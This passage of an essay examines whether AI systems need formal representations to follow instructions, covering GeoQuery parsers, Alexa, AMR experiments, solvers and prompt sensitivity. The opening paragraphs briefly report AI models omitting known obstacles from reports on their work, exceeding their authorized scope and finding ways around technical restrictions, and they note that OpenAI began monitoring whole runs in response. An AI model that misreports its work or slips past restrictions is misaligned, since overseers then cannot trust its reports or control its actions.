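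Later models have had mixed results. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, which OpenAI released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work.

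### What a formal meaning could have changed

Writing instructions formally can expose a contradiction before a system starts work. Suppose the traveler tells an assistant to book nothing without confirmation, and the traveler's employer has told it to book any suitable flight under £200 at once. With x ranging over suitable flights, the two rules are

∀x (Booked(x) → Confirmed(x))

∀x (price(x) < 200 → Booked(x))

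A program can work out that an unconfirmed flight at £180 makes it impossible to obey both rules, and can alert someone before such a flight appears. But it can't tell which rule should take priority, because neither formula contains that information.

A formal rule can also help when a model forgets an instruction, if a separate program stores the rule and checks every action against it. The model may lose track of the traveler's condition after several hours, but the program will still check for it.

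Getting the model to comply is harder. A formula in the prompt is just more text for the model to process, and the model can fail to follow it just as it can fail to follow English. The rule restrains the model only if other software enforces it, such as a booking system that rejects unconfirmed bookings. Even enforcement may not be enough. OpenAI's model found ways around technical restrictions, and the company warns that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole runs rather than single actions. A formal rule could also cover whole runs, but somebody would have to state in advance which outcomes are unacceptable.

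Even an exact translation of the sentence leaves out the one o'clock meeting and the traveler's budget. To include the meeting in a formula, somebody has to ask why the traveler is going to Oslo.

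## The argument that learning made formalization unnecessary

Language models handle requests that decades of hand-written translation rules could not, and some people conclude that following instructions never required the translation at all. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Hand-written rules for turning language into logic never covered the range of things that people ordinarily say.
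2. Systems that learn from data do cover it.
3. These systems carry out requests better than the older ones did, and don't merely write more fluent text.
4. They do this without producing a formal representation of what the request means.
5. The method that performs best shows what following a person's intent requires.

If all five are true, a system can follow a person's intent without formalizing what the person said.

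Much of the historical support for this argument comes from two well-known essays, though neither states the whole argument. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira urged people who work on language to stop looking for elegant theories and learn from enormous quantities of text instead. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton made a more general claim about 70 years of AI research. He argued that when researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, two general methods that can exploit ever cheaper computing power.

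His examples include chess, Go and computer vision. His main language example is speech recognition, where statistical programs in the 1970s beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He doesn't discuss following instructions. His examples make the conclusion plausible by analogy, but the premises need separate evidence.

### The price of writing rules

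The first premise is the easiest to defend. LUNAR needed new predicates and procedures for every new subject, and other projects required similar work. Halevy and colleagues cite Project Halo, which encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook for a program to reason with, at a cost of $10,000 per page. Encoding a trillion web pages at that price would cost ten quadrillion dollars. They also mention an English grammar that is more than 1,700 pages long and still informal and incomplete.

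According to *Learning Semantic Parsers* (Mooney, 2004), story-understanding programs of the 1970s and early 1980s could interpret a narrative in some depth, but each needed so much hand-coded knowledge that some could handle only three or four particular stories.

A program doesn't have to cover open language to be useful. A geologist querying a table of moon rocks doesn't need a system that can also discuss other subjects, and Mooney points out that many worthwhile applications depend on knowledge of one subject. But somebody still has to pay to develop each application separately, and he blames that cost for the failure of natural-language interfaces to spread.

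When Mooney wrote, it was much less clear whether learning did any better. Statistical methods had taken over the field, but largely by working on easier problems, such as labeling each word as a noun or a verb. Mooney quotes a phrase for this trend, "scaling up by dumbing down". A program that can label the words of any web page covers more English than LUNAR did, but it can't answer questions about rocks, as LUNAR could.

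Halevy and colleagues gave a partial answer five years later. Learning had its biggest successes in speech recognition and machine translation, which are difficult tasks, and they attributed this to the supply of examples. People translate documents and transcribe speech every day for their own reasons, which produces large collections of inputs paired with correct outputs. But people don't ordinarily write down the logical form of a sentence, so a parser that learns to produce logical forms depends on trained annotators, who are slow and expensive and tend to disagree.

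Direct systems, which go straight from request to response, have an advantage in training data, regardless of whether logic represents meaning well. They can learn from the many questions on the web that appear with answers, whereas almost none appear with formulas. Developers of instruction-tuned models still paid people to write and rank responses, but people need less training to rank two responses than to write first-order logic.

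### Questions about US geography

One small database allows a closer look at what learning replaced. The University of Texas at Austin distributes GeoQuery, a set of about 800 facts about US geography together with 880 English questions, each paired with a formal query. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction*, used an early version to compare a hand-built parser with a learned one. They asked people who knew nothing about the system to make up questions, and an analyst wrote the matching queries in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. For a question about the capital of the most populous state, the analyst wrote:

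```
answer(C, (capital(S,C), largest(P, (state(S), population(S,P)))))
```

The query asks for a C that is the capital of S, where S is the state whose population P is the largest.

Their learning program, CHILL, starts with a simple parser that reads a sentence from left to right and keeps the pieces it has interpreted so far on a stack. At each step the parser can apply one of several operations, such as moving the next word onto the stack or combining two pieces, but at first it has no rules for choosing between them. CHILL runs this parser on the training sentences, records the situations in which each operation led to the correct result and those in which it would have been a mistake, and looks for a rule that separates the two.

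Zelle and Mooney illustrate this with "the man ate the pasta", an example from a different task in which the parser identifies who did what. The parser should join "the man" to "ate" as the eater, but not "the pasta". From such cases, CHILL can form a class of words that contains "man", "boy" and "girl", and allow the operation only for words in that class. A linguist would call the class "animate", but CHILL forms it without being given that category.

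On new geography questions, Zelle and Mooney counted a query as correct if it returned the same answer as the analyst's. With 175 or more training examples, CHILL on average outperformed Geobase, the hand-built parser, and in the best of ten trials it answered 84% of the questions. Geobase was a sample application included with a commercial Prolog system, so outperforming it is weaker evidence against hand-written rules than outperforming LUNAR would have been. But a few hundred examples take less work to write than a grammar, and they are easy to replace. Mooney reports that CHILL also learned to parse geography questions in Spanish, Japanese and Turkish, and could answer some that were more complicated than any in its training data, such as "What states border states that border states that border states that border Texas?"

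However, CHILL depended heavily on its built-in parser. Zelle and Mooney tested the system with and without it on the grammatical analysis of questions about air travel. The full system scored 84% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct analyses, and the learning component alone scored 20%. Sutton's account allows for this, since he accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, and the later history of GeoQuery mostly supports him. In 2016, neural parsers by Dong and Lapata and by Jia and Liang, with far less hand-made structure, answered 87.1% and 89.3% of the questions in the standard test correctly. Zelle and Mooney used a different test, so the rise from 84% is only a rough indication of progress.

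All of these systems, from Geobase to the neural parsers, turned the English question into a formal query, which a database program ran. Learning meant that people no longer had to write the parser by hand, but the parser still produced a formal query.

### Parsing with a handful of examples

General language models reduced the labor further. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to continue text, without training it further. For each new question, they put up to 20 similar questions with correct translations into the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. They tested it on three collections other than GeoQuery, including Overnight, which contains database questions in eight subject areas.

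GPT-3 did not write the database query itself. Shin and colleagues had it rewrite each question in a stiff, restricted English, and a grammar then converted the result into a query by rule. "Which January 2nd meetings is Alice attending?" becomes

meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice

and every sentence of this kind has a matching query. The arrangement resembles Attempto Controlled English, except that the model has to learn the restricted language and the user can go on speaking normally. The software also consulted the grammar while GPT-3 was writing, and blocked any token that would have led outside the restricted language.

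With 200 examples to choose from in each subject area, GPT-3 answered 63% to 86% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. An earlier neural parser scored 43% to 77% with the same 200 examples, and 65% to 88% with its full training set of 640 to 3,535 examples. GPT-3 did worst on questions about blocks, the subject of SHRDLU's demonstration half a century earlier.

To find out what the restricted English and the grammar contributed, Shin and colleagues left out each in turn. On a sample of calendar questions, the accuracies were:

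| | Model writes restricted English | Model writes the query notation |
|---|---|---|
| **Grammar blocks invalid tokens** | 82% | 68% |
| **No blocking** | 68% | 50% |

The model did better when its output looked like the text it had trained on. Asked for "meetings that are not attended by alice", it kept the "not" when it wrote restricted English but dropped it when it wrote the query notation. The better results in English support the argument that learning made formalization unnecessary. However, the hand-written grammar raised accuracy in both columns of the table, which is evidence against that argument.

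The results were much poorer on SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a digital assistant about events, weather, places and people. With 300 examples, GPT-3 produced the correct program for about a third of the requests. A parser trained on 133,821 examples, which could also use the earlier turns of the conversation, did so for 73%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that the first few-shot parsers reduced labor far more than they improved accuracy.

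The fourth premise has a problem here, because a learned system that writes a query still produces a formal expression. A defender can reply that the query is needed only because a database accepts nothing else. It records what the database should do, and nobody has to regard it as the meaning of the English. That reply is fair, but it means the argument's conclusion applies only to meaning representations, not to target languages.

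Halevy and colleagues had already drawn much the same distinction, separating the problem of interpreting ambiguous language from that of making data precise enough for programs to exchange. They complained that people confused the two because both are called "semantic". A hotel booking service needs an agreed format for dates and prices, however well it interprets its customers' messages. An agreed format doesn't remove the need for interpretation, either. If a field labeled "Company Name" contains "HP", a program still has to work out whether that means Hewlett-Packard or the drilling company Helmerich & Payne.

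They also rejected the choice between logic and statistics as a "false dichotomy". Choosing a notation, filling it with knowledge and reasoning with the result are separate problems, so a system may learn the knowledge and still express it in logic. One program they describe collected statements from 100 million web pages, including that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis. It combined these two statements by logic to answer which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis. The essay supports the first two premises but gives little support to the conclusion.

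### Whether people got what they asked for

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to follow instructions. In 2022, InstructGPT provided the first prominent evidence that instruction tuning could change this. Raters preferred its responses to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The rate fell to about 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples meant to make it follow instructions, so part of the problem was how people had prompted it.

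A rater may prefer a response for reasons other than how well it follows the instruction, such as its politeness or organization. The raters were also usually not the people who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those people wanted and judge the response against that guess. If the traveler in London wanted the cheapest flight of the whole day, a rater who assumed otherwise would mark down the right answer.

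OpenAI met part of this objection by asking the raters more specific questions. They found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did, and less often failed to attempt the task at all. When a task required it to use only the information in the prompt, it made up facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Style alone can't explain these improvements in doing what the prompt says. OpenAI also reported that the model could still make mistakes when a prompt contained several constraints.

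More recent evidence supports the third premise, with a qualification. In Kunievsky and Evans's experiment, responsiveness to what the user wanted improved unevenly with scale. But the OpenAI models that exceeded their authorized scope in 2026 included some of the most capable systems in existence. Later models can carry out much longer and harder requests than InstructGPT could, which gives them more opportunities to do something nobody asked for.

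The premise also compares systems built for different jobs. LUNAR answered questions using a table of data on moon rocks. InstructGPT had no such table, but it could handle a much wider range of requests, such as writing an apology. Learned systems are plainly better at following the range of requests people make, but they aren't necessarily better at every narrow task for which somebody once wrote careful rules.

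### Alexa and Alexa+

Amazon's commercial voice assistant, Alexa, went through the same change. Amazon's developer documentation for the original Alexa describes a scheme of intents and slots. An intent is a named action that the software can perform, and a slot is a blank that the request has to fill. A developer who wanted Alexa to book flights would define an intent such as BookFlight, give it slots for the city and the date, and list sample phrases such as "book a flight to {city} on {date}". Alexa matched what the customer said to one of the intents, filled in the slots, and sent both to the developer's program as structured data.

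This system was already partly learned, because Alexa used the sample phrases as training data and could recognize wordings that were not on the list. But it could choose only among intents that someone had defined. It could not represent "arrives before noon" unless the developer had defined a slot for the arrival time.

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built around large language models. A language model interprets the request and selects which services to use, so customers can speak more loosely and make several requests in one sentence. Developers no longer have to define an intent and a list of phrases in advance for each kind of request.

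Those services kept their formal interfaces. Amazon's announcement describes "experts", which are groups of systems, capabilities, instructions and APIs for particular kinds of tasks, such as controlling lights or reserving a table. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of calls through which one program can use another. A restaurant's reservation system still needs a date, a time and a number of guests in the correct fields.

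Amazon's account describes how the company designed the product, but it doesn't measure how often either version did what customers wanted. The old Alexa may well have set timers as reliably as the new one. Amazon had strong commercial reasons to simplify its system, and it found that it could remove the fixed list of things a customer could mean, but it kept the formal calls that carry out actions.

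### From the best performance to what is required

The fifth premise, which moves from a record of success to a claim about necessity, is too strong as stated. The best-performing method at a given time may include features that contribute nothing, and it may lack features that would improve it. Early airplanes flew well without radar, but radar is still useful, especially in fog.

Part of the conclusion follows from a weaker premise, that at least one system follows a certain kind of request without a formal meaning representation. If so, following that kind of request doesn't require one, even if other systems do better. But this inference covers only the requests on which somebody has shown success, and only at the level of reliability achieved. It also leaves open whether adding a representation would help, which researchers test by giving models meaning graphs along with the sentence.

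Reliability matters because high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a system will handle any particular request correctly. If an assistant books the right flight 99% of the time, about 100 out of 10,000 travelers get the wrong ticket, and no one can tell from the average which 100. That accuracy would be excellent for restaurant recommendations, but a hospital that lets software order drugs would want to know that certain mistakes can't happen at all. Testing the software on a sample of past requests can't establish that.

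The defender's best reply is that formalization never delivered such a guarantee either. LUNAR failed on some questions at its demonstration despite its exact query language. If a question is translated wrongly, the database still runs the query exactly as written and answers a different question.

Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, show that a translation into logic can easily resemble the correct one but differ in meaning. They trained T5-Base, a small language model, to turn English sentences into logical formulas. The formulas scored 0.88 out of 1 on the usual measure, which is how many parts they share with reference formulas. The researchers then used a theorem prover, a program that works out whether one statement follows from another, to check the same formulas. Only 69% of them both implied their reference formula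 and were implied by it.

The usual score is lenient because it counts matching parts and ignores how the other parts change the meaning. In one example from Funakura and colleagues, the reference formula is true if somebody eats, and the other formula is true if something gets eaten. The two share half of their parts and get half marks, although neither implies the other. Across the models they tested, including GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, they found that formulas with good scores often had the wrong logic.

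So a formal step doesn't remove the risk of misunderstanding, because a model can misread the request and write the misreading in flawless notation. The step does produce something that another program can test, as the theorem prover did here. But the prover could do so only because it had a correct formula for comparison, which a traveler who types a request for a flight doesn't supply.

### What the argument defeats

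The argument is strongest against writing translation rules by hand, a method that none of the four senses of formalization requires. From GeoQuery to Alexa, learning from examples replaced most of that work, and the resulting systems took less work to extend. Some hand-writing remained, however, as Shin and colleagues' parser relied on a hand-written grammar.

The argument weakens the case for meaning representations more than for the other three senses of formalization. Researchers once expected such representations to improve translation, summarization and question answering. Funakura and colleagues, who work on producing them, acknowledge that the representations have played a smaller role in these tasks since large pretrained models arrived. A system can write the apology to the neighbor, or answer a question about Norwegian airports, without a meaning representation, so the claim that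 a machine must first write out the meaning is false for tasks of this kind.

LUNAR and SHRDLU had already worked without a complete theory of meaning, so the success of language models changes little for such a theory. Linguists also have other work to do, even if engineers leave the theory out of their products. In 2015, as deep learning spread, Manning's *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* pointed to many continuing efforts to design representations of language, including AMR and a common scheme for describing the grammar of all human languages. Opitz, Wein and Schneider, in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, accept that models now write fluently without special modules for grammar or meaning. They argue that the field still depends on linguistics for building datasets, evaluating systems, working with languages that have little written text, interpreting models,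 explaining their behavior and studying language itself.

Target languages are still used wherever the action takes place in software that accepts only exact input, and Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect otherwise. Sutton cites the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 as a case where massive search did better than programs that relied on human understanding of how to play well. That program could search enormous numbers of positions only because it had the rules of chess in exact form. Search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, thus often depends on a formal description of the problem.

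The argument applies even less to specifications, because none of its five premises is about checking. If a model usually books the right flight, that is a reason to let it try, but checking whether it did so this time still requires a definition of the right flight and a list of the flights that were on sale.

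## Whether a written-out meaning representation helps a language model

A language model that follows requests without a meaning representation might still follow them better with one. Several research groups have tested this by giving models a sentence together with its graph in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), the notation that needed ten lines for the Oslo request. A shorter sentence, "Her swan song disappointed her fans", has a smaller graph:

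```
(d / disappoint-01
   :ARG0 (s / song
      :mod (s2 / swan)
      :poss (s3 / she))
   :ARG1 (f / fan
      :poss s3))
```

The top line is the event, and the number 01 identifies one sense of the verb. ARG0 is whatever disappoints, and ARG1 is whoever is disappointed. The label s3 appears twice because the song and the fans belong to the same woman. The graph leaves out tense and word order, so "Her fans were disappointed by her swan song" has the same graph.

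AMR is attractive because, if two sentences with the same meaning share a graph, a system can compare the graphs and ignore the wording. Before large language models, adding AMR improved systems for detecting paraphrases, translating text and extracting information.

### Adding the graph to the prompt

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, gave GPT-4 examples from five tasks, first as plain text and then with AMR graphs from an automatic parser. In the event extraction task, the model had to judge whether a biomedical sentence describes a given interaction. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the measure differs by task.

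| Task | Score with text only | Change with AMR added | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| English–German translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Logical fallacy detection | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Event extraction | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Text-to-SQL | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Only the drops in paraphrase detection and event extraction were statistically significant. The small gain in text-to-SQL may well be chance.

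The last two columns look more promising, because AMR would be useful if someone could predict which examples it helps. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to do this, but when their best classifier predicted that AMR would help, it was right only about a quarter of the time. That is better than the 10% expected from random picks, but far too low to be useful.

The swan song sentence shows one way AMR can mislead. A swan song is a final performance, so "Her final performance disappointed her fans" is a paraphrase and "Her bird song disappointed her fans" is not. But the graph for the bird song sentence differs from the original only by having "bird" in place of "swan", while the graph for the final performance sentence replaces the song with a performing event and has a different structure. A system that relied on the graphs would choose the wrong sentence. On a set of paraphrase questions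 built around idioms, adding AMR lowered GPT-4's score by 6.6 points.

Errors by the automatic parser don't seem to explain the poor results. Jin and colleagues repeated the test on 131 sentences with graphs drawn by human annotators, this time asking GPT-4 to find names, dates and quantities. The human graphs helped no more than the parser's. GPT-4 could also read the graphs. In 50 paraphrase examples the researchers checked by hand, it listed the similarities and differences between two graphs almost perfectly, but its final answer matched that list only 80% of the time.

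Part of the drop in paraphrase detection may not be due to AMR, because the two prompts differed in more than the graph. The plain prompt called for a yes or no and then an explanation, while the AMR prompt called for GPT-4 to compare the graphs before answering.

### The best notation for a fixed model

Jin and colleagues explain the result by splitting a task into two stages. A function g turns the input x into a representation r, and a function h turns r into the output y:

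p(y | x) = p_g(r | x) × p_h(y | r)

Their example is arithmetic. Someone can write a sum as "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve" or as "388 + 12". A program that adds the second kind of input can be shorter, because it doesn't have to deal with English number words. Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does a given job. If developers are free to build or train the second stage, the best representation is the one that makes that stage simplest:

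g* = argmin_g min_h K(h), where h must turn g(x) into the correct y

For each way of representing the input, we find the simplest h that gives correct answers, then keep the representation whose h is simplest.

Someone who uses a finished language model can't change the second stage. The best representation is then the one with which that particular model makes the fewest errors:

g*_LLM = argmin_g E[δ(h_LLM(g(x)), y)]

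Here δ measures how wrong an answer is and E is the average over examples. The two formulas can have different solutions. AMR might be a better notation than English for a machine designed to use it, but still be worse for GPT-4, which was trained on a great deal of English and very little AMR.

People also do worse with unfamiliar notation. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), language models averaged 95.1% accuracy on a task about personal relations in English and 79.7% in an abstract notation. Human accuracy fell from 85% to 74%.

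The formulas are a simplified description of the experiment, because GPT-4 saw the sentence as well as the graph and could have ignored the graph. But they suggest that training the second stage to use AMR would be a fairer test of it.

### Training the model on graphs

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, ran this test on two 8-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained some copies on plain text and others on text with AMR graphs, for nine tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs. They also trained some copies to turn AMR into English first, in case the models weren't using the graphs because they couldn't interpret the notation.

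AMR gave no consistent benefit. Of 36 comparisons between training with and without graphs, two showed a significant difference, one favoring AMR and one favoring plain text. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two. The result favoring AMR was again in text-to-SQL, where Llama went from 57.1 to 58.3. But when the researchers trained Llama on that task alone, AMR made it slightly worse.

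The models already scored above 90 on several of these tasks, which left little room for improvement. So Nguyen and colleagues added four harder tasks with longer texts, including summarizing news articles and answering logic questions about a passage. AMR gave no clear gain on these either.

These results contradict a 2025 report by a separate team, also led by a researcher named Zhang, that this kind of training helped Llama 3.1 a great deal. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, that team's model scored 35.5 with text alone and 54.9 with meaning representations. Nguyen and colleagues' copy of the same model scored 90.9 with text alone and 91.3 with AMR. The earlier gain therefore probably came from a badly trained baseline. Nguyen and colleagues could not repeat the earlier experiment exactly because its code is not public.

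They also investigated why AMR doesn't help. A graph made from a sentence can't contain information that the sentence lacks, so it can help only by making relations easier to see. For 178 sentences, the researchers had another model describe the relations in each graph in plain English. They measured how well Llama and Qwen could predict these descriptions using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better.

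Before any extra training, Llama's perplexity was 4.42 with the sentence alone, 3.64 with the sentence and the graph, and 3.72 with the sentence and a list of the graph's concepts without their relations. The list accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement, which suggests that Llama had already inferred the relations from the sentence. Qwen did slightly better with the list than with the graph.

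Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Larger models generally understand sentences better, so they are unlikely to need the graphs more. AMR is also only one notation, and these experiments don't show how including such graphs in a model's original training would affect it. For the tasks researchers have tested, though, the claim that language models made meaning representations unnecessary holds up well.

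### How well models write such representations

A model has to write a meaning representation correctly for it to be useful to anything outside the model. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for AMR graphs of 30 sentences. Given five worked examples, all three produced the right format, but only GPT-4 produced any graphs that the researchers accepted as fully correct, for about one sentence in ten. A parser trained to produce AMR graphs scored 0.75 to 0.79 out of 1 for overlap with the correct graphs, while GPT-4 scored about 0.5 even after people had repaired its formatting.

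Ettinger and colleagues also asked the models to identify the events and participants in plain English, and the models made similar mistakes, so the notation was not the only problem. For "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", GPT-4 listed "in the windows" as a second event.

These models are now old, but GPT-5 also made many mistakes when Funakura and colleagues had it write logical formulas in 2025. With five examples in the prompt, its formulas scored 0.80 for overlap with the reference formulas, but a theorem prover found only 51% of them logically equivalent to the references. The small T5-Base model reached 69% after training on 2,392 examples. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 51% is weak evidence of what it could do with more time.

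The prover's check also depends on naming conventions. Nearly a third of the classified T5-Base errors involved predicate names, such as "loud" where the reference had "loudly". A model can make this mistake without misunderstanding the sentence. Other errors lose part of the meaning. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", T5-Base put the man on a bench but didn't specify what the woman was sitting on.

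The reference formula for that sentence is also flawed. It introduces one bench for the man and another for the woman, without requiring them to be the same bench. An automatic parser generated the reference formulas, and the researchers kept only those that led a prover to the right conclusion about a pair of sentences. A formula can pass that check and still omit something that any reader of the English would notice.

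Words with several meanings cause a different kind of error. Zhang and colleagues looked up each word in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and added the definitions to their parsers' prompts. To parse "Johanna went birdwatching. She saw a harrier, a kite, and a hobby" correctly, a model has to identify the hobby as a small falcon. On 500 sentences with unfamiliar word senses, the definitions raised the best model's score for choosing a sense close to the right one from 42.5 to 70.4. On ordinary sentences, its overlap score rose only from 90.7 to 91.4.

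The model still made some mistakes with the dictionary. It took "pen" to mean the writing instrument, rather than a female swan, when the pen "glided gracefully across the tranquil lake". The lookup was still a success, and the information it added was in ordinary English. It helped because the model lacked that information, whereas an AMR graph mostly repeats what the model can get from the sentence.

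### Giving the formula to a solver

In all the AMR experiments, the language model had to work out the answer itself. A model can instead translate a problem into a formal language and let another program solve it. Logic-LM and LINC, two well-known early systems from 2023, turn a problem into executable logic and call a solver, as *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. LINC uses a theorem prover, and Logic-LM can choose among several kinds of solver. Other systems do the same with programs that plan sequences of actions.

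He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared this approach with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step in English. Some of their problems were Zebra puzzles, which give clues about people in a row of houses and ask who lives where. One puzzle has three houses, three names, three lunches and three favorite colors. Its fourth clue reads "Peter is directly left of the person who loves the spaghetti eater." In Python, this becomes

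```
problem.addConstraint(lambda p, s: p == s - 1,
                      ("Peter", "spaghetti"))
```

where p is the number of Peter's house and s is the number of the house where someone eats spaghetti. The clue is clumsy English. Taken literally, it is about somebody who is in love with the spaghetti eater, and the translation sensibly ignores this.

Once all the clues are translated, the solver searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. Each of the three features can be assigned to the three houses in 3! = 6 ways, so there are 6³ = 216 arrangements. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶, or about 140 quadrillion. A solver can rule out large groups of arrangements at once, and it keeps an exact record of what it has tried.

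The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with chain of thought and with the best of the solver versions that He and Wang tried.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Code and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Arithmetic with one of the given numbers hidden | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Drawing conclusions from stated facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

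The solver helped most when the clues were easy to translate but the search was long. On the Zebra puzzles, CodeLlama, a much weaker model with 13 billion parameters, scored 35.2% with a solver, higher than GPT-4o without one.

The last row shows how badly translation can go wrong. Drawing a conclusion from facts about plants and carbon dioxide takes a good deal of knowledge that the facts don't state. A solver can use only what the model writes down, so one missing assumption can block the proof. But the comparison puts solvers at some disadvantage, because He and Wang used only Prolog for this task and gave GPT-4o no worked example. The same setup scored only 28.9% on the Zebra puzzles.

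### When the formal step pays

These results suggest that a formal representation helps when something other than the model computes on it. In Jin and colleagues' terms, the solver replaces h, the second stage. GPT-4 has to process AMR with a function it learned mostly from English, whereas a solver is built for the notation it receives.

The AMR and solver experiments used different notations and different problems, so comparing them is weak evidence for this hypothesis. He and Wang provide a closer comparison, because they asked GPT-4o for Python code both with and without an example. Without one, it tended to write step-by-step procedures that skipped part of the reasoning, and it solved 38.1% of the Zebra puzzles. With an example that turned each clue into a constraint and left the rest to the solver, it solved 71.7%. Accuracy rose when the solver did more of the reasoning, but the example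 may also have helped in other ways, such as by showing a tidy format.

The hypothesis needs two qualifications. First, an outside program is not enough, as the fall from 81.8% to 27.4% shows. Using one helps only if the model translates problems more reliably than it solves them. Second, an outside program was not always necessary. AMR improved older language models that did all the computing themselves, probably because those models were worse at finding the relations in a sentence. That benefit seems to have disappeared as models improved.

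The benefit of solvers could shrink in the same way. He and Wang begin their paper with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, but they tested GPT-4o and CodeLlama, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4o tended to deduce what it could from the clues and seldom tried a possibility and backtracked when it failed. Reasoning models routinely backtrack, so the 28.2% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do alone, and the solver's advantage has probably narrowed on puzzles of this size. The advantage should last longer on bigger puzzles, because the number of arrangements grows much faster than the number of clues.

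The solver would still be useful even if a model could solve every puzzle, because it can establish that the clues have no solution or more than one. If a model misreads "directly left" in the fourth clue as "somewhere to the left", the three-house puzzle has two solutions, with Peter in either the first or the second house. Such puzzles are supposed to have exactly one solution, so a solver that lists them all would reveal that there was an error. A solver that stops at the first solution, as the one in He and Wang's example does, might put Peter in the wrong house with no sign of an error.

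## How much rewording and reformatting change what a model does

A solver normally returns the same solutions when given the same constraints, but a language model may respond differently when someone rewords a request or changes its punctuation. This is a stronger argument for a formal step between request and action if the responses differ greatly, and if the differences are mistakes rather than harmless variations in expression.

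### Wording, layout and chance

An assistant shows paraphrase sensitivity if it books the right flight when the traveler types "Book the cheapest flight to Oslo that arrives before noon", but the wrong one when the traveler types "Of the flights that reach Oslo before noon, book the least expensive". It shows format sensitivity if it goes wrong because the traveler put the same details in a bulleted list. If the traveler sends exactly the same text twice and gets two different bookings, the cause is run-to-run randomness. Someone who tries each version only once can't tell whether the wording or chance made the difference.

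Most of the randomness is deliberate. The software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the likeliest tokens more or less dominant. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software picks it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

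Even greedy decoding can give different results for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters slightly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

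Chance alone can change a model's answer. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) sent identical prompts to four open models five times each, but did not report the temperature. The five runs produced more than one answer in 42.3% of cases.

### The first measurements

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews studies showing that rewording or reformatting a prompt can change how well a model performs. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that a different paraphrase could change which model scored highest. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was no more stable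 than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Webson and Pavlick found that models could keep performing well when their instructions were nonsensical, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Such a model must be picking up the task from something else, such as the worked examples in the prompt, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it follows instructions. In Kunievsky and Evans's terms, it lacks sensitivity to intent, whereas the models in the other studies lacked consistency.

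### How much of the effect was in the scoring

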